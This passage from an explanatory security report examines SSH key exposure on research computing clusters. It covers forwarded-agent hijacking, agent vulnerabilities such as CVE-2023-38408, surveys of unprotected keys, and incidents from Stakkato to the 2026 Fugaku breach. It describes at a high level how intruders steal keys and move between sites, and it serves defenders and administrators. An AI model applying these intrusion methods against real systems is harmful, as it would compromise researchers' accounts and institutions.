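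1. When Ruth loads the key, the loading program looks up each listed server in her known_hosts file and gives the agent the servers' public host keys along with the list.
2. When a client connects to an agent, it first sends a message that ties this agent connection to a particular SSH connection. The message contains the server's host key, the session identifier, and the server's signature over that identifier. Ruth's laptop sends one for the login node, and the client on the login node sends another for the code host. The agent checks each signature and builds up a record of the path.
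3. The login data that the agent signs now includes the destination's host key. The agent reads it, compares the destination and the path with Ruth's list, and signs only if both match.

If the intruder asks for a signature to log in from the login node to the rented cluster, the agent refuses, because Ruth allowed that destination only from her laptop. The intruder can't get around this by claiming the request is for the code host, because a signature for the code host doesn't work anywhere else. The agent also hides restricted keys from machines where Ruth hasn't permitted their use.

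This is the only safeguard built into the agent that would stop the attack on the rented cluster while still letting Ruth fetch code as before. But it depends on other people's machines as well as hers. Her laptop needs a recent client, agent and loading program. The login node needs a recent SSH client, and the code host needs a server that supports the new form of login data. If either lacks support, the agent won't sign and Ruth can't fetch her code. The login node's server can be older, because the agent doesn't require the new form of login data for connections that start on the laptop. On a cluster with an old enterprise version of Linux, the login node's client is worth checking first.

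The list also depends on Ruth's known_hosts file. A user in *Please help test recent changes*, a thread on an OpenSSH mailing list, objected that when people forward an agent, the final server's host key reaches the intermediate machine, but the restrictions need that key on the laptop. The same user expected people to specify jump hosts incorrectly. If Ruth listed the login node as a destination through the jump host, the restriction would fail, because the jump host only relays the SSH connection and doesn't appear in it. A cluster with many login nodes behind one name could make the list harder to set up, since each node may have its own host key. Miller recommends certificates for servers, which would let Ruth's laptop recognise all the nodes through one authority.

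Even with a correct list, the intruder on the login node can use the key for the code host and relay access to the agent so that other machines can make requests through the node. A malicious machine can also make the path look longer than it is, though it can't forge the final destination. Miller therefore advises users to think of a restriction as permission to use a key through a machine, rather than from it. If Ruth's key gives write access to the training code, the intruder can add a few lines that her next job on the rented cluster will run.

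Few users are likely to have destination restrictions on their keys, because ssh-add, the program that loads keys into the agent, sets none by default, according to its OpenBSD manual page. Keys with restrictions can't be used to sign code changes, and in 2022 the agent's reasons for refusing a request appeared only in debugging logs that are off by default. In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-39832* (2026) reported that an SSH library for the Go programming language silently dropped the restrictions when it added a key to a remote agent, so the key worked for any destination. If Ruth forwards her agent with an old client that doesn't send the new messages, the agent can't detect that first hop.

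### Flaws in the agent itself

So far the intruder has used forwarding as OpenSSH's developers designed it. Bugs have sometimes given attackers more.

CERT Coordination Center's *SSH authentication agent follows symlinks via a UNIX domain socket* (2001), also known as VU#19124, reprints a January 1998 advisory on the first well-known SSH agent vulnerability, which didn't involve forwarding. The agent put its socket in a private directory under /tmp, the shared folder for temporary files. But the SSH client of the time normally ran as root, whoever started it, and didn't check permissions carefully enough when it connected to a socket. A user could trick their own client into connecting to someone else's agent and log in to other servers as that person. On a shared login node, the bug would have let any user use another user's agent, which normally requires root. Version 1.2.22 fixed it.

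CVE-2023-38408 was more serious for anyone who forwarded an agent, because it let an attacker run code on the laptop. Abbasi (2023), in *CVE-2023-38408*, announced it for Qualys, the security company that discovered it. To work with some hardware tokens, the agent loads a library, a file of shared program code. It accepted requests through a forwarded connection to load any library in the laptop's /usr/lib directory. Only an administrator can normally put files there, and the agent unloaded an unsuitable library at once, but loading some libraries has side effects. According to the extract of Qualys's advisory in inks' *CVE-2023-38408* (2023), the researchers combined four such effects, all from libraries in official Linux packages, into a reliable attack.

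Sources disagree about what the attacker needed. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38408* says the attacker must also be able to write to the laptop's file system, which would make the flaw much harder to use. Qualys's account mentions no such condition and relies on libraries already installed on the laptop. Qualys built the attack, so its account is the better guide. A laptop without suitable libraries would still have been safe from that particular attack.

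A successful attack would have removed the main protection that forwarding offers Ruth, because code running under her account on the laptop can copy her key files, including the one without a passphrase, and record the other key's passphrase when she types it. The flaw affected OpenSSH versions before 9.3p2 and came from an incomplete fix for a 2016 bug, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-38408*.

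OpenSSH 10.1, released in October 2025, moved agent sockets from /tmp to a directory inside the user's .ssh directory, including the sockets that a server creates for forwarding (OpenSSH, 2025). OpenSSH made the change because many sandboxed programs with restricted access to the file system can still use /tmp, which could be enough to let them reach the user's agent. The move helps if Ruth runs an untrusted program that can access /tmp but not her home directory. It offers no protection from a program in a container that includes her home directory, or from root, which can open the socket in either place.

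On a cluster, the move puts sockets on the network file system that holds everyone's home directories. To allow for this, OpenSSH includes a shortened hash of the machine's name in each socket's path, and by default the agent removes only stale sockets from its own machine. An intruder on a compute node may see the file for Ruth's login-node socket but can't connect through it, because this kind of socket works only on the machine that created it.

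In August, version 10.5 of OpenSSH (2026) fixed a bug that had undermined two of the newer protections. A locked agent refused the messages that identify a connection as forwarded, so a remote user could do things that OpenSSH meant to allow only on the laptop, including adding hardware tokens, the feature used in the 2023 attack. They could also use keys that had destination restrictions. The bug affected only people who locked their agents, so Ruth could have been exposed if she had locked hers as a precaution.

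More such bugs are likely to turn up soon. In the notes for the same release, the OpenSSH team says it has received many security reports made with the help of AI models, and that in several cases a second researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already identified. The team expects attackers to be able to find these bugs too, and has started to publish releases more often, so a laptop updated once a year will miss most of them.

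## Audits and measurements of SSH keys in use

An SSH server shows its own public key to anyone who connects, so anyone can count servers' keys by scanning the internet. *Active and Passive Collection of SSH key material for cyber threat intelligence* (Dulaunoy, Huynen and Thirion, 2021) describes a database of servers' keys that covers 10.3 million addresses. Users' keys are much harder to count because the private keys are on laptops and in home directories, and the authorized_keys files are on servers that outsiders can't log in to. Most figures on users' keys therefore come from people who already had access: volunteers, a software company's customers, and a few administrators who searched their own machines.

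### Private keys on volunteers' machines

Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, gave volunteers a script that collected information about SSH files. A user could run it on one account, and an administrator could run it as root on every account on a machine. The script recorded whether each private key file was encrypted. It also collected the server addresses in each user's known_hosts file and scrambled them in a way that kept neighbouring addresses together.

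The team received data from 173 machines with 2,477 accounts. Universities were well represented, with 73 of the machines at .edu addresses. Administrators of 63 machines contributed 2,359 of the accounts, and the other 110 machines contributed only 118.

The script found 447 private key files, of which 276 (61.7 percent) had no passphrase. At most 11 percent of accounts had an unprotected key, even assuming that each of those 276 files belonged to a different user, because most accounts had no private key on the machine.

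The known_hosts files listed 12,035 different addresses. About 36 percent of these appeared in the file of someone who also had an unprotected key, though the script didn't test whether any of the keys worked at those addresses.

A small number of users and machines accounted for much of the exposure. Five percent of users had connected to more than three quarters of the addresses. Four machines each had over 100 users and over 1,000 destinations, and Schechter and colleagues inferred that people used them as gateways to other systems. A cluster's login node can easily be used the same way.

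The team also calculated how many machines an attacker could reach by following known_hosts files from one machine to the next. From a typical starting point, more than a hundred machines were within two steps and about two thousand within three. The calculation assumes the attacker could break into most SSH servers through a software flaw, so it measures how connected the machines were, and an attacker with only stolen keys would have reached fewer.

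The 61.7 percent figure is still one of the few with a clear numerator and denominator, but it is over twenty years old. The volunteers weren't a random sample, and the figure combines keys that people used by hand with keys made for automated jobs. It also covers only the machines where someone ran the script, so a user with an unprotected key on a shared server might have had a protected one on a laptop, or the reverse.

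### Three million keys at one customer

The largest counts of authorized keys come from SSH Communications Security, the company that Tatu Ylonen founded and ran. Its *SSH Key Management* page describes a financial customer with 3 million keys on 15,000 servers, or 200 per server. These came from 750,000 distinct key pairs, so each pair appeared about four times on average. Another customer had 4.5 million authorized keys on 100,000 servers, or 45 per server.

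Ylonen's slides for an internet standards meeting, *SSH User Key Management*, give a range of 8 to 200 authorized keys per server in large organisations. The upper figure may come from the customer with 3 million keys, which averaged 200 per server. Ylonen told iTnews, in *SSH inventor proposes best practice guidance*, that some customers had up to two million keys that nobody could account for.

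The company sells software for finding and managing keys, so it benefits when these numbers are alarming. The counts are still fairly believable, because counting keys only requires access to the files. Establishing how many of the keys anyone still uses is much harder.

### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

People often repeat the claim that up to 90 percent of authorized keys are unused. It goes back at least to February 2017, when Ylonen made it in an article for security executives. He repeated it in a conference paper, *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019). NHIMG's *SSH key management still breaks down without lifecycle governance*, a summary of a guide by the access-management company StrongDM, later presented the figure as something that "research shows".

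| Source | Unused keys | Where | Keys with root or other privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ylonen, 2017 | About 90% | "Many cases" | About 10% of all authorized keys |
| Ylonen, 2019 | About 90% | Several large financial institutions, and later in the paper "many" environments | About 10% of all authorized keys |
| NHIMG | Up to 90% | Some large organisations | 10% "of those" |

Ylonen gave the 10 percent in the last row as a share of all authorized keys, though the row's wording makes it sound like a share of the unused ones. Ylonen didn't say how many of the unused keys had root access.

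To decide that a key is unused, an auditor has to compare the lines in authorized_keys with login records over some period. Ylonen mentions "extensive monitoring" and, in the earlier article, system logs, but he doesn't say how long the monitoring lasted, how many organisations it covered, or how much the results varied between them. The length of the period matters a lot because a key used only for an annual audit can look unused in six months of logs, and an emergency key may go years without a login even though people still want to keep it.

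The percentage also depends on whether it counts keys or lines. Ylonen reports that a single key can open tens of thousands of servers, and gives keys for emergency response as one example. If a bank had one such key on 20,000 servers and had never needed it, a count of lines would include 20,000 unused lines for that key. A few keys like this could push the unused share towards 90 percent on their own.

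The sample may also be unrepresentative, since it consisted of organisations that had worked with a key-management company, often because they suspected a problem. In the 2019 paper, Ylonen lists his company's Universal SSH Key Manager among the products that help to fix such problems.

The claim could still be roughly right for large, old organisations. If nobody removes keys, the unused ones will eventually outnumber the rest, and Ylonen found some authorized keys that were 10 to 20 years old. But there is no good reason to apply the number 90 to a university cluster or an AI company.

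Ylonen also writes that in most of the environments he saw, the vast majority of private keys had no passphrase. *Automated Access Using SSH Keys*, an earlier draft of recommendations by Ylonen, Kent and colleagues (2013), explains that most keys in most organisations are for automated logins, which rarely use passphrases, while people who log in by hand commonly do use them. His finding therefore applies much better to the key Ruth's nightly script uses than to the one she unlocks each morning.

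Vendors also quote surveys, such as one by Dimensional Research, cited by NHIMG, in which 40 percent of organisations said they replaced their keys only occasionally or never. Survey answers like these reflect what respondents believe about their organisation, and Ylonen's experience suggests that many don't know. He estimated that only one or two of the dozens of large enterprises he knew could have replaced their keys in a reasonable time after a breach.

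### Administrators who searched their own systems

*authorized key lime pie* (Wesemann, 2013) describes a community college with the same problem that the research centre had when Ruth left, except that people were using the old keys. Wesemann was helping the college with security when staff noticed remote logins to shared student accounts, even though a teacher had just reset all the passwords and erased the home directories for a new course.

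The clean-up script had deleted everything except hidden files and directories, whose names start with a dot, so the .ssh directories and their authorized_keys files survived. Some of these files dated from 2011, and some held a dozen or more public keys. Nobody knew who had the matching private keys, but Wesemann assumed that former students had added the public keys and that a few still logged in now and then.

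Wesemann then searched the college's other Unix machines for files named authorized_keys. One file, dated 2008, belonged to an employee who still worked there but did not know what the matching private key was or where to find it. The logs showed no abuse of that account. A reader pointed out that the search would have missed authorized_keys2, the second file the server reads.

The article covers one college and gives no totals for stale keys or accounts checked. But it provides direct evidence that people keep using leftover keys after a password reset, and none of the larger counts do.

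*Protect your privates!*, an earlier article by the same security specialist (Wesemann, 2010), also draws on an auditor's experience rather than a count. It reports unprotected or badly protected private keys in "pretty much every" recent audit of Unix systems. Some were in the shared folder for temporary files, and others were in home directory backups that any user on the machine could read.

Lev Lafayette's *Monitoring HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH* describes the search closest to a GPU cluster, in which administrators at the University of Melbourne looked for private keys without passphrases in users' home directories. They preferred to test each file by trying to open it with an empty passphrase, which works whatever the file's name is. The usual shortcut is to search for text that appears at the start of some key files.

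Administrators could check for unprotected keys with a script around ssh-keygen or a small program that uses an SSH library. The program needs a library recent enough to read the current key format, and clusters often run older software. One such check covered more than 3,000 accounts in under 1.5 seconds. Lev Lafayette suggests combining the check with a tool that watches for new files, so that administrators learn of an unprotected key as soon as someone creates or copies it.

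The article gives no count of the unprotected keys the search found, although key counts exist for Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan. A raw count would be hard to interpret because it would include any keys that users or the site had made for jobs inside the cluster. The search also can't check keys on a researcher's laptop, and it doesn't flag a key with a weak passphrase such as "test". But it takes few enough resources that any cluster could run it daily.

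Rented machines can come with someone else's keys. Ylonen cites a study by Balduzzi and colleagues of machine images on Amazon's cloud, which are templates for new servers. About a thousand images had authorized keys installed, and more than two hundred contained recoverable private keys. A researcher who starts a GPU server from a stranger's image may be giving that stranger a login, and she won't find out if she checks only the keys she added herself.

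### Seventeen million public keys

Outsiders can collect users' public keys from some code hosts without access to anyone's machine. GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad, a smaller host run by Canonical, let people download the keys that users have registered. Bäumer and colleagues, who found the flaw in PuTTY, collected keys from all three in June 2023 and again in January 2025. They left out Bitbucket because it doesn't give strangers access to users' keys.

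The paper's total of 31.6 million counts a key twice if it appears in both collections. The second collection had about 17.1 million distinct keys. The researchers tested them for every known weakness they could check efficiently at that scale.

Most of the tests concerned RSA, an older type of key. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who can split it into those primes can compute the private key. In the 2025 collection, the researchers found:

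- 98 keys so short that an attacker with a lot of computing power could factor them. The limit they used was 829 bits, the size of a number that another team factored in 2020 with 2,700 core-years of computation.
- 139 keys that came from weak randomness. The best-known cause is a bug in Debian Linux, discovered in 2008, which left so few possible keys that an attacker can try them all in a few hours.
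- 149 keys with small or shared factors. The researchers suspect that many of these are typing or copying errors, where one changed character turned a good public key into a bad one. The owner can't log in with such a key, but an attacker who factors the damaged number probably can.

These groups total at most 386 keys, or about one in 44,000. About 77,000 other RSA keys were shorter than the 2,048 bits that current rules require, but nobody is known to be able to break most of them.

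The code hosts could have blocked some of the weak keys. When the researchers tried to upload deliberately weak keys, GitHub rejected several kinds but accepted an RSA key affected by the Debian bug. GitHub closed their report as out of scope.

For Ruth, these results are mostly reassuring, because an attacker is very unlikely to work out her private key from her public key. The main danger is that someone steals a private key file that has no passphrase, and the study can't measure how many keys are stored that way. A passphrase encrypts only the private key file, so neither the public key nor the signatures that a server receives show whether there is one. The same key may also be stored both ways, since Ruth could have an encrypted file on her laptop and an unencrypted copy on a cluster.

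A public key shows whether its private key is held on the common type of USB security token, because those keys have their own algorithm names. They made up about 3.5 percent of one rare key type and less than 1 percent of Ed25519 keys, the modern type that now accounts for almost half of the keys on GitHub. Well under 1 percent of all keys were therefore visibly hardware-bound. The true share is somewhat higher, because some smart cards and security chips use ordinary algorithm names.

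The collection also can't show which keys grant access to anything besides a code host, or whether their owners still use them. But anyone can download a researcher's public keys from GitHub, guess a username, and sometimes find out whether a cluster's login node would accept one of the keys.

### Servers that accept attackers' keys

Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025) used the same question in *Catch-22* to look for break-ins. If a server accepts a key known to belong to an attacker, someone has probably broken in and added the key.

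The security company Bitdefender supplied 52 such keys, which it had collected from malware, incident investigations and honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. The researchers then scanned the internet between April and July 2024:

1. They looked for servers that answered on port 22, the standard port for SSH, or on port 2222, a common alternative.
2. They generated a new key that no server could know and asked whether the server would accept it. About 0.2 percent said yes, which meant that they would say yes to anything, so the team excluded them.
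3. They asked about each attacker's key for three usernames: root, admin and udatabase.
4. They stopped as soon as the server answered. They didn't have the private keys, so they couldn't have logged in.

(The paper describes a positive answer as an encrypted challenge, but that belongs to the original SSH protocol. A current server simply confirms that it would accept the key.)

The team sent each address no more than one login attempt an hour, so a full pass over one port took 37 days. About 16.9 million servers gave usable responses, and another 8.3 million returned errors or timed out.

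The researchers report more than 21,700 compromised systems in 144 countries, but this figure counts addresses, and one machine can have several. On port 22, which accounted for nearly all of the addresses, they found 16,753 different host keys. This may slightly undercount the machines, because some cheap devices share a host key. Either way, roughly one server in a thousand accepted an attacker's key.

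One key accounted for 16,535 of the 22,938 matches on port 22, so the result mostly describes a single campaign. One of the machines that accepted this key was a core router at a large European internet provider. Bitdefender had seen a different key in the most attacks, which suggests that honeypots give a distorted picture of what attackers do elsewhere.

Some matches weren't break-ins. The Chinese code host Gitee accepted several attackers' keys for all three usernames because its server accepts any key that a user has registered. The attackers apparently had accounts there. Another key appeared on a group of servers that the attackers may have owned.

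Munteanu and colleagues found few compromised machines in university networks, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of university servers they tested. Their scan is also poorly suited to research clusters. It would miss a key that an intruder added to a user's account, because it didn't try that user's username. It also can't reach the many clusters that are behind a jump host.

The researchers argue that attackers are unlikely to evade the test by using a different key on every machine, because keeping track of thousands of keys is too much work. That is reasonable for someone running a botnet, a large network of hijacked machines, but an intruder who wants one company's model weights needs only one new key, which would not be on any list.

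The scan led to some repairs. The team passed its results to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network operators about break-ins, and to Germany's national computer emergency team. *Catch-22*, a later article about the project (Munteanu, Fiebig and colleagues, 2025), reports that follow-up scans showed a clear decrease but doesn't give its size.

### Keys that nobody has counted

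No AI company appears to have published a count of its SSH keys, and the bank figures are a poor substitute. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has had twenty years to accumulate old key entries. But both have grown quickly and run a lot of automated work, which is how the banks ended up with so many keys.

No one seems to have published how many AI researchers keep a private key without a passphrase on their laptop, either. A company that manages its employees' laptops could measure this for its own staff by running the Melbourne test on those machines. No one has published how many users forward their agents to a typical login node, although an administrator with root could count the agent sockets in a few minutes.

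Measuring how long keys last after their owners leave their jobs would take more work. Someone would have to match the lines in authorized_keys to named people, compare them with the dates those people left, and check a year or more of logs for later logins. Ylonen says many organisations would rather not know, because security regulations would require them to act on the answer.

Finding former employees' keys on a rented cluster may require records from both the provider and the customer. The provider can list the keys in each account, but only the customer knows which employees have left, and it may have no list of the keys.

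## Intrusions at research computing centres, 2004 to 2026

Intruders have used stolen SSH logins to move between research computing centres for more than twenty years. Researchers often have accounts at several centres and connect to them from whichever machine they are logged in to. Incident reports describe fairly well how intruders moved between centres, but are much less clear about how the first password or key leaked.

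### Stakkato

*The Stakkato Intrusions* (Nixon, 2006) describes break-ins by an intruder with the alias "Stakkato" at hundreds of supercomputing sites, universities and companies over about 15 months from late 2003. Leif Nixon worked at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre.

The intruder moved from site to site with stolen SSH passwords. In April 2004 Stanford University warned that someone was cracking or intercepting passwords to get into its shared Linux and Solaris machines, then exploiting operating system flaws to become root. Markoff and Bergman (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Internet Attack Is Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* that the intruder replaced the SSH program on compromised machines with an altered copy that recorded passwords, which allowed the break-ins to continue.

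SSH encrypts a password before sending it across the network, but the altered program captured it before encryption. When a researcher logged in to an infected machine and connected from there to another centre, the intruder learned the second centre's address and a password that worked there. If she had kept a private key on her laptop and made every connection from the laptop, the program would have had nothing to record. If she had instead forwarded her SSH agent to the infected machine, the intruder could have used it.

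Nixon says the series included the theft of source code for Cisco's router operating system and the 2004 intrusion at TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing centres. Markoff and Bergman reported that investigators believed the intruder had penetrated thousands of computers.

Even after a centre reinstalled its machines and reset its passwords, it was exposed again as soon as one of its users logged in from an infected machine elsewhere, so no centre could end the intrusions alone. In 2009 American prosecutors charged a Swedish man over the break-ins at Cisco and NASA, and later handed the case to Sweden. The full number of victims is unknown because any count leaves out the sites that never noticed.

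### Phalanx2 and the 2008 warning

By August 2008 attackers were doing much the same thing with keys. US-CERT (2008), then the American government's computer emergency team, warned of it in *SSH Key-based Attacks*. The attacks on Linux systems went like this:

1. The attacker logged in with a stolen SSH key.
2. They used a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to become root.
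3. They installed Phalanx2, a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence and preserves their access.
4. Phalanx2 and its supporting scripts collected the SSH keys on the machine and sent them to the attacker, who tried them on other systems at the same site and elsewhere.

Stakkato's altered program could capture a password only when someone typed it, whereas Phalanx2 could take every key file on the machine at once, including those of people who hadn't logged in for months. On a login node that mounts everyone's home directories, that could include the keys of every user at the centre.

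The rootkit hid its own directory from the command that lists files, but administrators could still detect it by counting subdirectories. Many Linux file systems record how many subdirectories each directory contains. If the number recorded for the system's configuration directory was one higher than the number listed, one was hidden. US-CERT cautioned that attackers could change the signs of infection by changing the rootkit's settings.

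US-CERT told administrators to look first at keys used for automated jobs, because these usually had no passphrase. After a confirmed break-in, it advised them to disable key-based logins on the affected systems where possible, audit all the keys there, and notify the keys' owners. Notifying the owners matters most to other sites, because a centre can't revoke a key on another site's server.

The warning is good evidence that attackers had automated the theft of keys, but US-CERT didn't say how many victims there were or how the attackers got their first keys. They may have guessed some of these, because the Debian bug that made some keys predictable had become public three months earlier. US-CERT didn't say whether the bug played any part.

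### The European shutdowns of May 2020

On 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, to users after an intrusion on the login nodes. The same day, the organisation that coordinates computing clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced that security incidents had made five of them unavailable. Over the following days, centres in Jülich, Dresden and Garching near Munich also shut or isolated systems, and CSCS in Switzerland cut off outside access to its machines.

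The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published details of two sets of attacks in *Attacks on multiple HPC sites* (2020). In both, the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The team described the two sets separately and didn't attribute them to the same people.

The attacker in the first set of intrusions wanted processor time to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. Some victims' machines did the mining, some relayed its results towards the attacker's server, and others carried the attacker's own connections, which often came through the Tor anonymity network. The attacker used a malicious kernel module to hide the work on some machines, and at one site mined only at night, when fewer people would notice the load.

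The second set of intrusions had victims in China, Europe and North America, and EGI listed the attacker's purpose as unknown. The attacker left two small hidden programs in a font directory on infected machines. Robert Helling, a physicist in Munich, analysed them and found that one gave an ordinary user root access and the other removed traces from the logs.

EGI couldn't fully explain how the attackers stole the credentials. Some sites found altered SSH programs, as in the Stakkato case, but others didn't. At some of those other sites, the attackers could have copied private keys from home directories, which anyone with root can do without altering anything. Some of the 2020 victims may have lost passwords rather than keys, because "SSH credentials" covers both.

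ARCHER's operators invalidated every user's password and SSH key. When the service came back later that month, users needed both a password and a passphrase-protected key to log in. This helps against an intruder who has only a copied key file. An altered SSH program on another cluster could still record the password, and the passphrase too if the user kept the key there. Some centres, including CSCS, later adopted certificates that expire within a day or so.

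All of these centres ran shared research systems, so a research group training models on one would have lost access along with every other user. The published reports don't trace the first entry to any researcher's laptop, but they don't rule that out.

### Kobalos

Research centres had another intruder at around the same time. *A wild Kobalos appears*, by M.Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021) of the security company ESET, describes the malware Kobalos, a backdoor that lets an intruder back in to run commands. It is only about 25 kilobytes and works on Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris.

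On many infected machines, Kobalos was part of the SSH server. The server behaved normally unless a connection came from one particular source port, a number that the connecting computer usually picks at random. ESET looked for victims by scanning the internet with connections from that port, and warned the owners of servers that reacted differently. This scan is more direct than the one by Munteanu and colleagues because it detects the malware rather than a line in authorized_keys.

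ESET also found an altered SSH client on most of the infected machines. It recorded the user name, password and destination of each connection and saved them in an encrypted file. ESET thinks stolen credentials were one way the intruders spread, and recommends two-factor login for that reason. It couldn't establish how the intruders first got in, though some of the machines ran old or unpatched software that would have been easy to exploit.

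The victims included large research clusters, an internet provider in Asia, an American security company and some personal servers. CERN's security team told ESET that Kobalos was in use before the other incidents at research centres, and nobody could connect it to the cryptocurrency mining. ESET never learned what the intruders wanted. One guess is that they may have been interested in the data, since they could run commands on research clusters for months without mining anything.

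The altered client that ESET describes took passwords, so it is weaker evidence of key theft than Phalanx2. But Kobalos also let its operators read files, and an intruder who can read files as root doesn't need a special tool to copy a private key.

### Fugaku

RIKEN, a government-backed research institute, runs Japan's flagship supercomputer, Fugaku, in Kobe. Fugaku was the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2020 and is the core of HPCI, a national network that connects the computers of Japanese universities and research institutes.

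In an earlier break-in at HPCI, someone gained administrator access to a temporary server that managed its users, according to *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), a notice from the University of Tokyo's computing centre (東京大学情報基盤センター). The centre feared that about 400 user names with encrypted passwords had leaked. The data at risk didn't include SSH keys, and the centre found no further damage at the time.

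From 10 to 13 November 2026, an intruder was inside the network that RIKEN uses to operate Fugaku. The intruder got in through a public web dashboard that showed how busy the machine was, not through a researcher's laptop. 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a Japanese news report on RIKEN's first notice of 16 November, describes how the intruder used the page to reach the internal network, tampered with several servers there and left malicious programs on some of them.

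The intruder also obtained a key that gave administrator access to servers that make up Fugaku. Japan's science minister, Yoshihiro Seki, disclosed this at a press conference on 17 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). No public account describes where the intruder found the key or what they did with it. Nor does any identify it as an SSH key, though administrators normally use SSH keys to log in to such servers. If it was one, the stolen key may have let an intruder who broke in at the edge of the network reach users' files.

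The intruder then went through some users' home directories, where researchers had left keys for other institutions' supercomputers and for cloud services. On 20 November RIKEN reported signs that someone had collected and moved 430 credentials, 233 of them private keys without a passphrase and 197 with one.

Fugaku has no GPUs, but its user database also covered RIKYU, a new RIKEN machine for AI research with 1,600 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The intruder may have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 RIKYU users. RIKEN hasn't reported that the intruder entered RIKYU itself, and the 430 credentials came from home directories on Fugaku.

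The exposed data included the names, email addresses and user IDs of Fugaku's 4,222 users. RIKEN later added to this list their postal addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers and the type of document each person had used to prove their identity. It found no sign that the intruder had taken the documents themselves. The exposed data would help someone send a researcher a convincing email, and RIKEN warned users to expect such emails.

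### The 430 credentials

About 54 percent of the stolen keys had no passphrase. Two decades earlier, Schechter and colleagues found 61.7 percent among their volunteers, which is surprisingly close for such different groups of machines. The Fugaku figure covers only the keys that this intruder collected from a cluster, where researchers often put keys so that jobs can send data elsewhere without anyone typing a passphrase. Keys on the same people's laptops may be better protected.

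Ruth left this kind of key in her home directory at the research centre. She meant no harm and did not break into anything. The 233 keys on Fugaku suggest that many other users have also left such keys in their home directories.

The other 197 keys are safe only if their passphrases are hard to guess, so RIKEN was right to ask users to replace both kinds. Anyone who used a protected key on Fugaku while the intruder was there had another reason to replace it. An intruder who controls a login node can record a passphrase as the user types it, although RIKEN hasn't reported that this happened.

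The total may also leave out access keys, the codes that programs use to control cloud services. They are much like the token that Ruth's jobs use to reach her checkpoints, and a passphrase wouldn't have protected them. In its first notice, RIKEN gave access keys as another example of what the home directories held. The 233 and 197 private keys add up to exactly 430, so either the intruder took no access keys or the total doesn't include them.

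RIKEN's wording on what the intruder did with the credentials has shifted:

| Date | RIKEN's account of onward use |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The intruder tried to connect to other systems with some of the credentials |
| 20 November | RIKEN found traces of outside connections with some of them |
| 3 December | A third party tried to connect to other systems with some of them |

Newspapers read the second version differently. *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026), from Kobe's local paper 神戸新聞, reports signs of actual connections to outside systems. The readings don't necessarily conflict, because Fugaku's logs could record that a connection to another centre's SSH port opened without showing whether the login succeeded, which only the other centre would know. RIKEN hasn't named any of the systems involved. The intruder therefore certainly tried to use Fugaku's users to get into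 other institutions, but it isn't certain that any attempt succeeded.

### The chance of a usable key on a login node

The numbers from Fugaku allow a rough estimate of what an intruder would find on a smaller cluster. At most 233 of 4,222 users, or 5.5 percent, had an unprotected key in the intruder's collection. The share would be lower if any user had more than one of the 233 unprotected keys.

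Now take a login node with 50 users like these. The chance that a given user has no such key is 94.5 percent. The chance that none of the 50 has one is 0.945 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 6 percent. So the intruder finds at least one usable key with a probability of about 94 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.055)^50 ≈ 0.94

On average they would find between two and three. Thirteen users are enough to make the chance better than even.

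The calculation assumes that each key has a different owner, that every key still opens an account somewhere, that the intruder can read all 50 home directories, and that users' habits are independent of each other. An intruder with root on a login node can often read all the home directories, but the other three assumptions are doubtful. Some of the keys were probably old and no longer worked. Members of a research group also tend to copy each other's scripts and the key setup they need, so the keys would be concentrated on some clusters and missing from others.

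The true share of users with an unprotected key could also be well above 5.5 percent, because the intruder may have searched only some of the home directories. RIKEN reported that the keys came from "some" users' home directories, and the public accounts don't make clear whether the intruder searched them all. The next table shows how much these assumptions affect the estimate.

| Assumption | Users with a usable key | Chance of at least one among 50 |
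|---|---|---|
| One working key per owner, all directories searched | 5.5% | 94% |
| Two keys per owner, or half the keys no longer work | 2.8% | 75% |
| Five keys per owner | 1.1% | 43% |
| One key per owner, but only half the directories searched | 11% | 99.7% |

The 94 percent figure is therefore more an illustration than a forecast. The lowest of these figures, 43 percent, is still nearly an even chance, and many login nodes serve far more than 50 people. With 200 users and five keys per owner, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

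A centre can search its own machines for unprotected keys, as administrators did in Melbourne, so it doesn't have to rely on this kind of estimate.

### How RIKEN responded

RIKEN and the contractor that maintains its operating systems noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November and began to investigate. The times below come from RIKEN's first notice, and the middle column gives the time elapsed since RIKEN confirmed the intrusion.

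| Time | Hours after confirmation | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November, 16:33 | 0 | Confirms the intrusion |
| 13 November, 20:59 | 4 | Reports to the science ministry |
| 13 November, 22:07 | 6 | Isolates the system that the intruder came through |
| 14 November, 04:30 | 12 | Takes Fugaku out of service and blocks outside access |
| 14 November, 20:20 | 28 | Replaces the administrators' keys |
| 15 November, 10:51 | 42 | Informs the other HPCI institutions |
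| 15 November, 16:18 | 48 | Emails users, stops all jobs and revokes every user's public key for Fugaku |
| 16 November, 17:55 | 73 | Reports to the privacy regulator |

RIKEN protected Fugaku fairly quickly but was slower to protect other institutions where the stolen keys opened accounts. Those institutions learned of the danger almost two days after RIKEN had confirmed the intrusion, and up to five days after the intruder first got in. RIKEN may not have known about the keys at first, and the public timeline doesn't show when it found out. But an operator who knows that an intruder has had access to home directories can assume they contained keys.

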